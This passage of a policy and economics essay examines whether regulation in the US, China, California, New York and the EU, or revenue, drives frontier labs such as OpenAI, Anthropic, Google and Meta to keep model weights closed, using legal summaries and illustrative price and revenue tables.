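Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba says the model rivals the leading American ones. Epoch lists an earlier model, Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API, though Alibaba published smaller Qwen3 models. Like OpenAI and Google, Alibaba now publishes some models and withholds others, but the gap between its open and closed models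 is much smaller.

The Chinese government is also gaining more control over releases. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and APIs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

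The exemption protects only what is already public, so a lab might need a licence to release a new model, depending on the final wording. Officials could grant such licences routinely for years and then refuse one for a model they considered too dangerous or too valuable. The ministry says that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Some Chinese developers have begun to show similar caution. Z.ai has delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot filtered the training data for K3.1 Pro.

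If the leading Chinese labs stopped publishing, their existing models would stay available, but attackers would have to wait for someone else to improve on them. The best new open models might then come from American companies such as Amazon and Meta. In early December Ergo was nearly twice as far behind the frontier as K3.1 Pro. With a gap that long, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would give defenders almost six months by keeping their weights closed, and if any of them published, it would add much more risk than it would now.

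## Whether regulation favours closed or open models

Supporters of open weights often argue that regulation pushes labs to keep their models closed. This is plausible because a company that controls every copy of its model can more easily follow rules that require monitoring or quick corrections. China's proposed export controls could let officials there decide whether the next Kimi model's weights are published, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answer to other governments.

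Few of the rules in force in December 2026 favour closed models. Several impose fewer requirements on developers that publish their weights, and the US government's most drastic intervention of the year took two closed models off the market.

### Federal support for open models

The US government has favoured open weights under two presidents. In July 2024 the Biden administration's Commerce Department saw no need to restrict them for the time being, as Fortune (2024) reported. The Trump White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025, went further and included a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI.

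Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) overstates this section of the plan by summarising it as a call for developers to make open models freely available. The passage describes open models as ones that developers give away, but the plan leaves the decision to each developer, so OpenAI can ignore it without breaking any rule. The plan directs federal agencies to help, for example by giving startups and academics better access to computing power.

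The support may also be fairly shallow. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026 lists twelve subfields of AI and autonomy without mentioning open weights. But the lists are not meant to be complete, and the White House science office is still due to produce a separate AI plan.

### The voluntary review of frontier models

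On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a review for models with advanced hacking abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The National Security Agency runs classified tests, and its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

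The White House had rejected a May draft that allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also bars using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing AI models.

The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, but the framework that officials wrote to carry it out does. Officials presented the framework to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. It explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once they are released. A company whose closed model is under review must limit its employees' access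 to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

The developer of a closed frontier model may therefore lose up to a month, while the developer of an equally capable open model loses no time. Fortune (2026) noted that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but that the framework leaves out the models Washington worries about most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. It relies on voluntary cooperation, and Chinese labs are unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

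On safety grounds, open models have the weakest case for exemption, because a review before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw. Applying the same threshold to everyone would spare weak open models automatically. That would address a better defence of the exemption, which is that American open models were well behind the closed frontier in August and would rarely have qualified for review.

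Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models to the AI framework (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models that reach frontier-level capabilities.

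There was no public sign by early December that it had done so. Officials could also have changed the framework without telling anyone outside the companies, since it is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published it, and the threshold for coverage is classified. A lab considering publishing a strong model in 2027 may not know whether the government expects to see it first.

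Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to regulate such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Events in June 2026 showed that "voluntary" might mean little. Khawam recounts that on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic to require an export licence for foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both models worldwide as a result. Americans lost access too, though the licence requirement did not apply to them. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, and both models came back after nearly three weeks.

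The legal basis was uncertain. Export law covers sending goods, software or technical information abroad, and a Fable customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. The Commerce Department had long treated the remote use of a computer in the United States as a service, not an export of the software running on it.

On 24 June, Altman told OpenAI staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this period. The request came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science offices. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), it was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI launched the model on 9 July.

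People who favour closed weights can point out that both interventions depended on the lab's control of its model. Officials had a security concern, Anthropic switched the models off, and customers got them back with better protection.

Supporters of open weights can use the same events to show that API access is fragile. A bank in Frankfurt now has to consider the risk that the US Commerce Department could stop its software from working, and Anthropic can't remove that risk by reassuring the bank about its own conduct.

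I think each side is right about its own point. The withdrawal is equally good evidence that closed weights give governments a way to limit harm and that customers suffer when a government uses it. It is poor evidence that officials prefer open models, since they acted on closed models because they could. To stop an open model they feared as much, officials would have to act before publication, perhaps with less evidence of danger than they had against Fable.

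### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed through Elon Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

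- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim for its board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

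Meta and Nvidia both publish weights and both signed the accord, so they evidently do not see it as an obstacle. It could still become one, depending on what "deployment" means. Meta can monitor Muse Spark Open during training and on its own servers, but not on a stranger's computer. If the auditors count every downloaded copy as deployed, no publisher of weights can comply. If they consider deployment finished once the weights are public, the publisher's duty to monitor ends at that point, while the developer of a closed model must keep monitoring for as long as it sells the model. The internal standards due in January may show which reading the companies have chosen.

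The accord does not cover some important publishers of weights. Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open model in early December, has not signed it, and neither has any Chinese lab.

### Limits on Chinese models

The proposals that would most directly restrict open weights are aimed at Chinese developers. One would put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods and technology. By June 2026 a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

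Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the NSA's September accusations of distillation renewed the speculation, but that the government had not listed anyone over distillation by mid-October. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American chips and software, but would not by itself stop an American company from downloading DeepSeek's weights.

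The government has restricted its own use of these models. An order dated 24 July, which became public in October, tells federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have (Farrell's *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (2026)). It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which includes tools that contractors built on DeepSeek's free weights. The order does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions (Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026)).

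China's commerce ministry called the move an abuse of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Two proposals in Congress would go further, though neither was law when Zhou described them. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop the federal government from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that depends on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and would keep their models out of the Defense Department. It also covers models substantially derived from theirs by methods such as fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

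The derivative rule would be hard to enforce. A contractor can fine-tune Qwen and rename it without disclosing its origin, and an inspector might need the contractor's training records to prove where the weights came from. The rule could also apply to an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers.

None of these measures penalises openness itself, and the DeepSeek order applies to the company's API as much as to its weights. The measures favour American open models in one respect, because a federal agency that wants to run a model on its own machines can no longer choose DeepSeek and may soon lose the other Chinese options. That gives OpenAI and Google somewhat more reason to publish good open models, though still not their best ones.

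### Why export law barely reaches published weights

Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so a ban on Chinese weights coming in would need a different kind of law. The Commerce Department can block some dealings with technology suppliers that foreign adversaries control, and it used this power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. But Kaspersky's product needed constant updates from the company, whereas an American who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro from another American's server may never deal with its developer, Moonshot.

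The president might not be able to use economic sanctions to block the import or export of model weights, because the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. No court has decided whether model weights are informational materials.

US export regulations generally do not apply to unclassified software and technology already published without restrictions. The Biden administration kept this exclusion in January 2025, when it wrote the first export rule for model weights. The rule covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

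Officials who wanted to stop an American open model would therefore have to act before publication. The Commerce Department could try sending the lab a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The lab could argue that publishing takes the weights outside the regulations, or that the First Amendment protects publication. A court would then have to decide.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The administration's latest rule targets the most obvious one, AI chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule may weaken or delay the next Chinese model, but it does not affect models that are already public.

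### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the state law that matters most to frontier labs. It applies to companies that train a "frontier model", one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning by the developer. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. Companies below the revenue cutoff still have to publish transparency reports and disclose incidents, although Amodei has described them as exempt.

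The law treats open and closed models almost identically. It defines deployment as making a model available to others to use, modify or copy, so publishing the weights triggers the same report as launching an API. A large developer must also explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft, a burden that publishing the weights removes.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have been much harder on open models. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling critical harm, and required them to consider what versions of the model modified by other people could do. Supporters of open weights campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

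New York made a similar change within a single law, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state will be able to fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

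The computing threshold in both laws is now a poor test of whether a model is at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This implies that a few took more, which would keep Anthropic itself under both laws. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model, so the laws may not require one for some of the world's most capable models, though Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway.

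The best open models are probably even further below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token, so to reach 10²⁶ operations, its initial training would have needed about 400 trillion tokens, many times what developers have reported using. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. A lab could currently publish a very strong model without that model bringing it under either law.

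Both laws may also face a federal challenge. The law firm Lathrop GPM says the June order builds on a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws, known as federal pre-emption. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so overriding one would take Congress or the courts.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also exempts open models from some of its duties. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market has had four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint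 a representative there.

The licence has to let people use the model freely. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, rule out licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Apache 2.0 qualifies, so Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, which use it, probably do too. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has commercial limits, so that model probably doesn't qualify.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. On Meta's figures, Muse Spark Open would have passed 10²⁵ operations after training on about 40 trillion tokens, a realistic amount. The larger gpt-oss model probably stayed below the limit, since its 2.1 million processor hours come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at 40%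 of their theoretical speed.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how a company can show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies.

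Two passages in the Code bear directly on open weights:

- Signatories must secure a model's weights until they publish or delete them. They need not do so at all if anyone can already download a more capable model, which amounts to a test of marginal risk.
- Safeguards have to withstand attack, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and signatories must take into account how they plan to release the model.

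The first passage reduces the requirements on developers of open models, but the second greatly increases them, because developers have to show that retraining won't make their models unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss are the kind of evidence they would need, and nobody has published such evidence for a frontier model that was then released openly. Above the threshold, the Act's wording treats open and closed models alike, but the Code makes it harder to publish weights, for a good technical reason.

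The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days too late for that grace period. A withdrawal order would affect Claude much as the Commerce Department's letter did in June, but it would remove only the official downloads of an open model.

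### Whether these rules push labs to close their weights

| Rule | Who it covers | What it demands | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Federal agencies | Support for open models | None |
| Executive order and framework (June and August 2026) | Developers of leading closed models that volunteer | Government access for up to 30 days | Removes the review, unless officials have changed the framework |
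| Commerce Department letter (June 2026) | Anthropic | A licence before foreigners use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Would have put existing copies largely out of reach |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six signatories | Controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | None in writing, but developers cannot monitor downloaded copies |
| DeepSeek order (July 2026) | Federal civilian agencies | Removal of DeepSeek products | None |
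| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Reports, incident disclosure, risk framework | Same reports, but no more duty to secure the weights |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Large developers, with the same thresholds | Similar, with faster incident disclosure | Probably the same as in California |
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | Removes the documentation duties under a free licence |
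| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated ones | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No exemption, and safeguards are harder to prove |

Only the rule in the last row gives a lab a clear legal reason to keep a strong model closed, and it requires evidence rather than banning release. In the United States, a company that wanted only to minimise its legal duties would publish the weights of its best model, because it would skip the federal review and could stop guarding the weights.

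The history doesn't support the claim well either. OpenAI closed GPT-3 in 2020, and Anthropic was keeping Claude closed in early 2023, before any of these rules existed. Meta attended the meeting on 4 August at which officials said the review would skip open models, and six days later it promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2. The exemption may have made that decision easier, but Zuckerberg gave other reasons, and a 6,500-word essay was probably under way before the meeting.

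Europe offers the best example of regulation changing a release. In 2024 Meta published its Llama 3.2 models but would not let people and companies based in the EU license the ones that handle images. It had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and its main worry seems to have been privacy law. Meta still published the weights for everyone else, so regulation mainly affected who could lawfully use the models.

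Regulation can influence a lab beyond its existing duties, because companies also plan for lawsuits and for laws that don't exist yet. These fears are harder to measure, and they affect open models more than closed ones.

A victim of an attack might sue the developer of the model that the attacker used. In the United States the claim would probably be for negligence, and the result is hard to predict because of the lack of precedent that Mishcon de Reya noted. A court might find that a lab was careless to release a dangerous model it could never correct, or it might hold the criminal who retrained the model responsible instead. The developer of a closed model could also be liable, because its logs may contain evidence that it had reason to suspect an attacker and did nothing. But it can limit the damage by closing the attacker's account, whereas the publisher of an open model has no way to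 cut off access.

In the EU, a new law on defective products covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims will not need to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a university or a volunteer, but it may not protect Google or Meta, which publish models partly to help their businesses. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer, so a lab would have a defence if an attacker had removed the safeguards. The law covers injuries and damage to private property, but not a company's lost profits, so it would matter more after a biological attack than after the theft of a bank's records.

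Companies probably fear future rules more than lawsuits. Amodei wants mandatory tests for capable models, and the accord's signatories accept that its measures may become law. If Congress made developers responsible in 2028 for dangerous models in circulation, OpenAI could add safeguards to its API or retire a model, but it could do neither for weights it had published in 2027. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise waiting, even though no current American law requires it. The secrecy of the federal framework makes planning harder, since a company may not be allowed to see the threshold that applies to its models.

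Fear of this kind might explain some of OpenAI's hesitation over a successor to gpt-oss, though OpenAI has not said so. It is a poor explanation for why Anthropic keeps even its old models closed, because none of the rules in the table would burden the company much for publishing a Claude model from 2023, and the risk of a lawsuit over such a weak model would also be small.

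## How far revenue explains the choice

Regulation explains little of why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. Critics usually suspect the motive is money, since a company that publishes its best model gives away the product it sells. In July 2026 Axios noted that all three still depended on the closed business model, although OpenAI and Google had signed the letter defending open weights.

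### What publication does to the price

A lab pays to train a model once, before selling access to it. It then pays for the chips and electricity used to produce each answer. The price of access has to cover that running cost and part of the training cost. A company that downloads published weights has no training cost to recover, so it can profit at any price above the running cost. Once several companies host the same model, they undercut each other until the price is only slightly above the running cost. The lab that trained the model then has to match them or lose customers.

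Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run. Customers will buy a billion batches of a million tokens before a better model replaces it. As the only seller, the lab charges $6 a batch, while competing hosts would charge $2.20. In the table, the lab matches the hosts' price once the weights are public and keeps every customer, which is a generous assumption. It makes 80% of its sales in the first six months.

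| | Never published | Published after six months | Published at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches sold at $6 | 1 billion | 800 million | None |
| Batches sold at $2.20 | None | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Income after running costs | $4 billion | $3.24 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Result after training costs | $1 billion profit | $0.24 billion profit | $2.8 billion loss |

Lower prices would increase use of the model, but probably not enough to cover the cost of training. At a margin of 20 cents a batch, the lab would have to sell 15 billion batches to recover that cost, 15 times as many as in the example. A licence that charged hosts a fee could recover some of the money, but only from hosts against which a court could enforce it.

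The 80% figure is realistic for Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter. The commercial reason to keep a particular model closed therefore weakens quickly. Publishing an old model's weights could still take customers from the lab's new one. But if open models trail the best closed models by three or four months, people can already download something better than a typical six-month-old model.

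### What open and closed models cost

Open models are cheaper than closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Kitson. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. An open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 cost 30% as much.

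The best open models are now very large and expensive to run, and chips are scarce. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first time Mozilla had seen the list price of an open model go up. Competition pushes prices down to the running cost only when hosts have enough chips to serve everyone.

Prices for a given level of ability have nevertheless fallen sharply. Kitson reports an estimate by the investment research company Morningstar that the price of processing the same amount of text equally well fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. Open models are only one cause, since closed labs also undercut each other, and better software and chips reduce running costs. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

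Some customers are switching to cheaper models, a risk that Matt Rogers, chief executive of the startup Mill, called "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. These figures imply that customers paid at least roughly twice as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open ones. They evidently thought Claude was worth it for some of their work, and Anthropic would lose most of that premium if other companies could host the same model.

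### What OpenAI and Anthropic stand to lose

Both companies have grown very fast, but only Anthropic comes close to covering its costs.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Recent valuation | About $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

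Anthropic's figures come from its amended securities filing, as summarised in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges. With those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's revenue figure is the one it gave investors, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in a quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The two revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels.

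Selling access to its models has become much more profitable for Anthropic. According to Parekh, the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Publishing the weights of its best model would put most of the remaining 52 cents of each dollar at risk.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. Its filing lists about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. At the end of September, the company had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Anthropic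 can probably cancel some of these contracts, but it must pay for most of the computing power it has firmly ordered even if customers stop buying Claude.

OpenAI has not published an equivalent filing because it has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though that figure may have changed since. Half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, who mostly pay for ChatGPT as a finished product. Publishing a model's weights would threaten that half less than the rest, because few of OpenAI's 100 million paying users would set up the model themselves.

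Anthropic tells investors in its filing that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow" and that substantially all of its revenue comes from its AI tools. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a related warning that rivals could use distillation to copy Claude's abilities and sell cheaper products. The effect on prices so far is modest. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

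The research company New Constructs is much more pessimistic. It concluded in October that Anthropic has no viable business, partly because of open models, according to *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper. Investors still paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares in November, in the largest stock market debut on record.

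Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its shareholders cannot simply demand the most profitable policy. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This legally allows the directors to accept lower revenue for the sake of safety, or to publish weights if they think that best for the public, but the company's $895 billion in commitments leave it little financial room to do either.

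### Who makes money from open models

Many supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Cheaper models increase demand for the chips and servers that run them, just as cheaper printers increase demand for ink.

Nvidia is the clearest case of a company with a financial reason to release open models. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Nvidia can offer powerful open models at low cost because it mainly wants to sell more chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Cloud companies earn money from hosting whichever model a customer chooses, and they keep more of it if they don't have to pay the developer. Amazon gains in both ways because it designs its own AI chips and rents out servers. But it also owns part of Anthropic and resells Claude, so it doesn't want closed models to become worthless.

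Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In his 2024 essay on open-source AI, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue the way it would a closed lab's. Meta also avoids depending on a competitor's model for its own products. Moonshot does sell access, but it is short of chips, so it can gain more from the customers that publication attracts than it loses to other companies that host its models.

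### Altman's 2022 email

A closed lab can also use an open release against its competitors. On 1 October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had helped release the image generator Stable Diffusion that August, and the model quickly became very popular.

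Altman expected this to discourage other developers from publishing models of the same strength, and added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which became public through *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins.

If OpenAI gave away a GPT-3-level model, a startup that planned to sell access to a similar one could not charge much, so investors would have little reason to fund it. OpenAI would lose some income from its oldest products, such as GPT-3, which was already more than two years old, but it would keep the revenue from better ones.

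The email is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought about open weights commercially, but it doesn't support the usual accusation that they kept everything closed for revenue, because Altman's commercial argument was in favor of publishing. That argument wasn't decisive, since OpenAI published no model of this kind for almost three years. By then many others had, including Meta and DeepSeek, so gpt-oss could no longer keep competitors out of the market, though it could still take users from them.

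The passage also complicates the case for the middle course, because a weak open model from a rich lab may help users and researchers today while making it harder for anyone to finance an independent competitor. Someone who wants open weights in order to spread power should care who publishes them and why.

### Whether open weights reduce investment

Dean Ball of OpenAI warned that open weights could lead to "AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American. His worry seems to be partly about investment. The argument is that if anyone can host a new model as soon as it is ready, its developer can't recover the training costs. Investors who expect this won't pay for the next model, so either progress slows or governments have to fund development.

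A lab that relies on access fees would struggle to recover its training costs if it published weights at launch, as the price example shows. But investment wouldn't necessarily stop. Nvidia, Amazon and Meta can recover training costs in other ways. A lab could also keep each model closed for a few months, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2.

Recent experience doesn't support the stronger version of the worry either. Anthropic raised its record sum four months after the launch of Kimi K3, when investors knew how close open models were. But those investors presumably expected Anthropic to keep its best models closed. The round therefore shows that labs can raise money while open models trail by a few months, but it isn't much evidence of what would happen if the leading labs published their weights too.

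Slower investment is also a disadvantage only to people who want AI to develop quickly. Gold, who asked Amodei to support compulsory publication, wanted it because it would slow development. Amodei also wants to limit how fast frontier AI advances. Anyone who agrees with him but counts slower investment against open weights needs to explain why publication is a worse way to slow development than the alternatives. One good reason would be that publication makes dangerous models available to everyone and cuts the budgets that pay for safety research.

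### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Axios reported in July 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics argue that scrutiny of open-weight models could lead to it. Rules meant to make AI safer could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

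Labs that sell closed models have a real financial incentive to support regulation. They gain customers if a law removes free models, and a rich company can afford a testing requirement that would ruin a small one. In November, dozens of researchers and founders also accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" in an open letter that Ma quotes.

Amodei responds to the charge by saying that Anthropic has never sought a ban and prefers rules that exempt smaller companies. In October 2025 he answered an earlier accusation from Sacks by pointing out that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is a fair answer about startups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't cover Moonshot, Meta or a startup that trains its own models, which are the competitors a strict test for open weights would stop.

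In reply, OpenAI restated its support for openness within a national framework. It has not yet described that framework, so nobody can tell whether the rules would favour OpenAI.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence than their statements. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would have subjected it and its competitors to independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the results, and penalties that the state's attorney general could pursue in court. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors would be unlikely to support giving the state power to sue it, although a company with Anthropic's revenue can bear such fixed costs more easily.

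If the closed labs were trying to capture federal regulators, they had not succeeded by December 2026. Unless officials had secretly changed it, the government's review framework burdened closed frontier models but not open ones. Capture is therefore a better description of a risk of future rules than of the current ones.

### Which decisions revenue predicts

Revenue and safety are often reasons for the same decision, so most of the labs' decisions can't show which mattered more. The next table compares the decisions to expect from each motive.

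| Decision | Expected from revenue? | Expected from safety? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI and Google publish weaker models | Yes, if these attract developers without replacing paid models | Yes, if the models add little risk |
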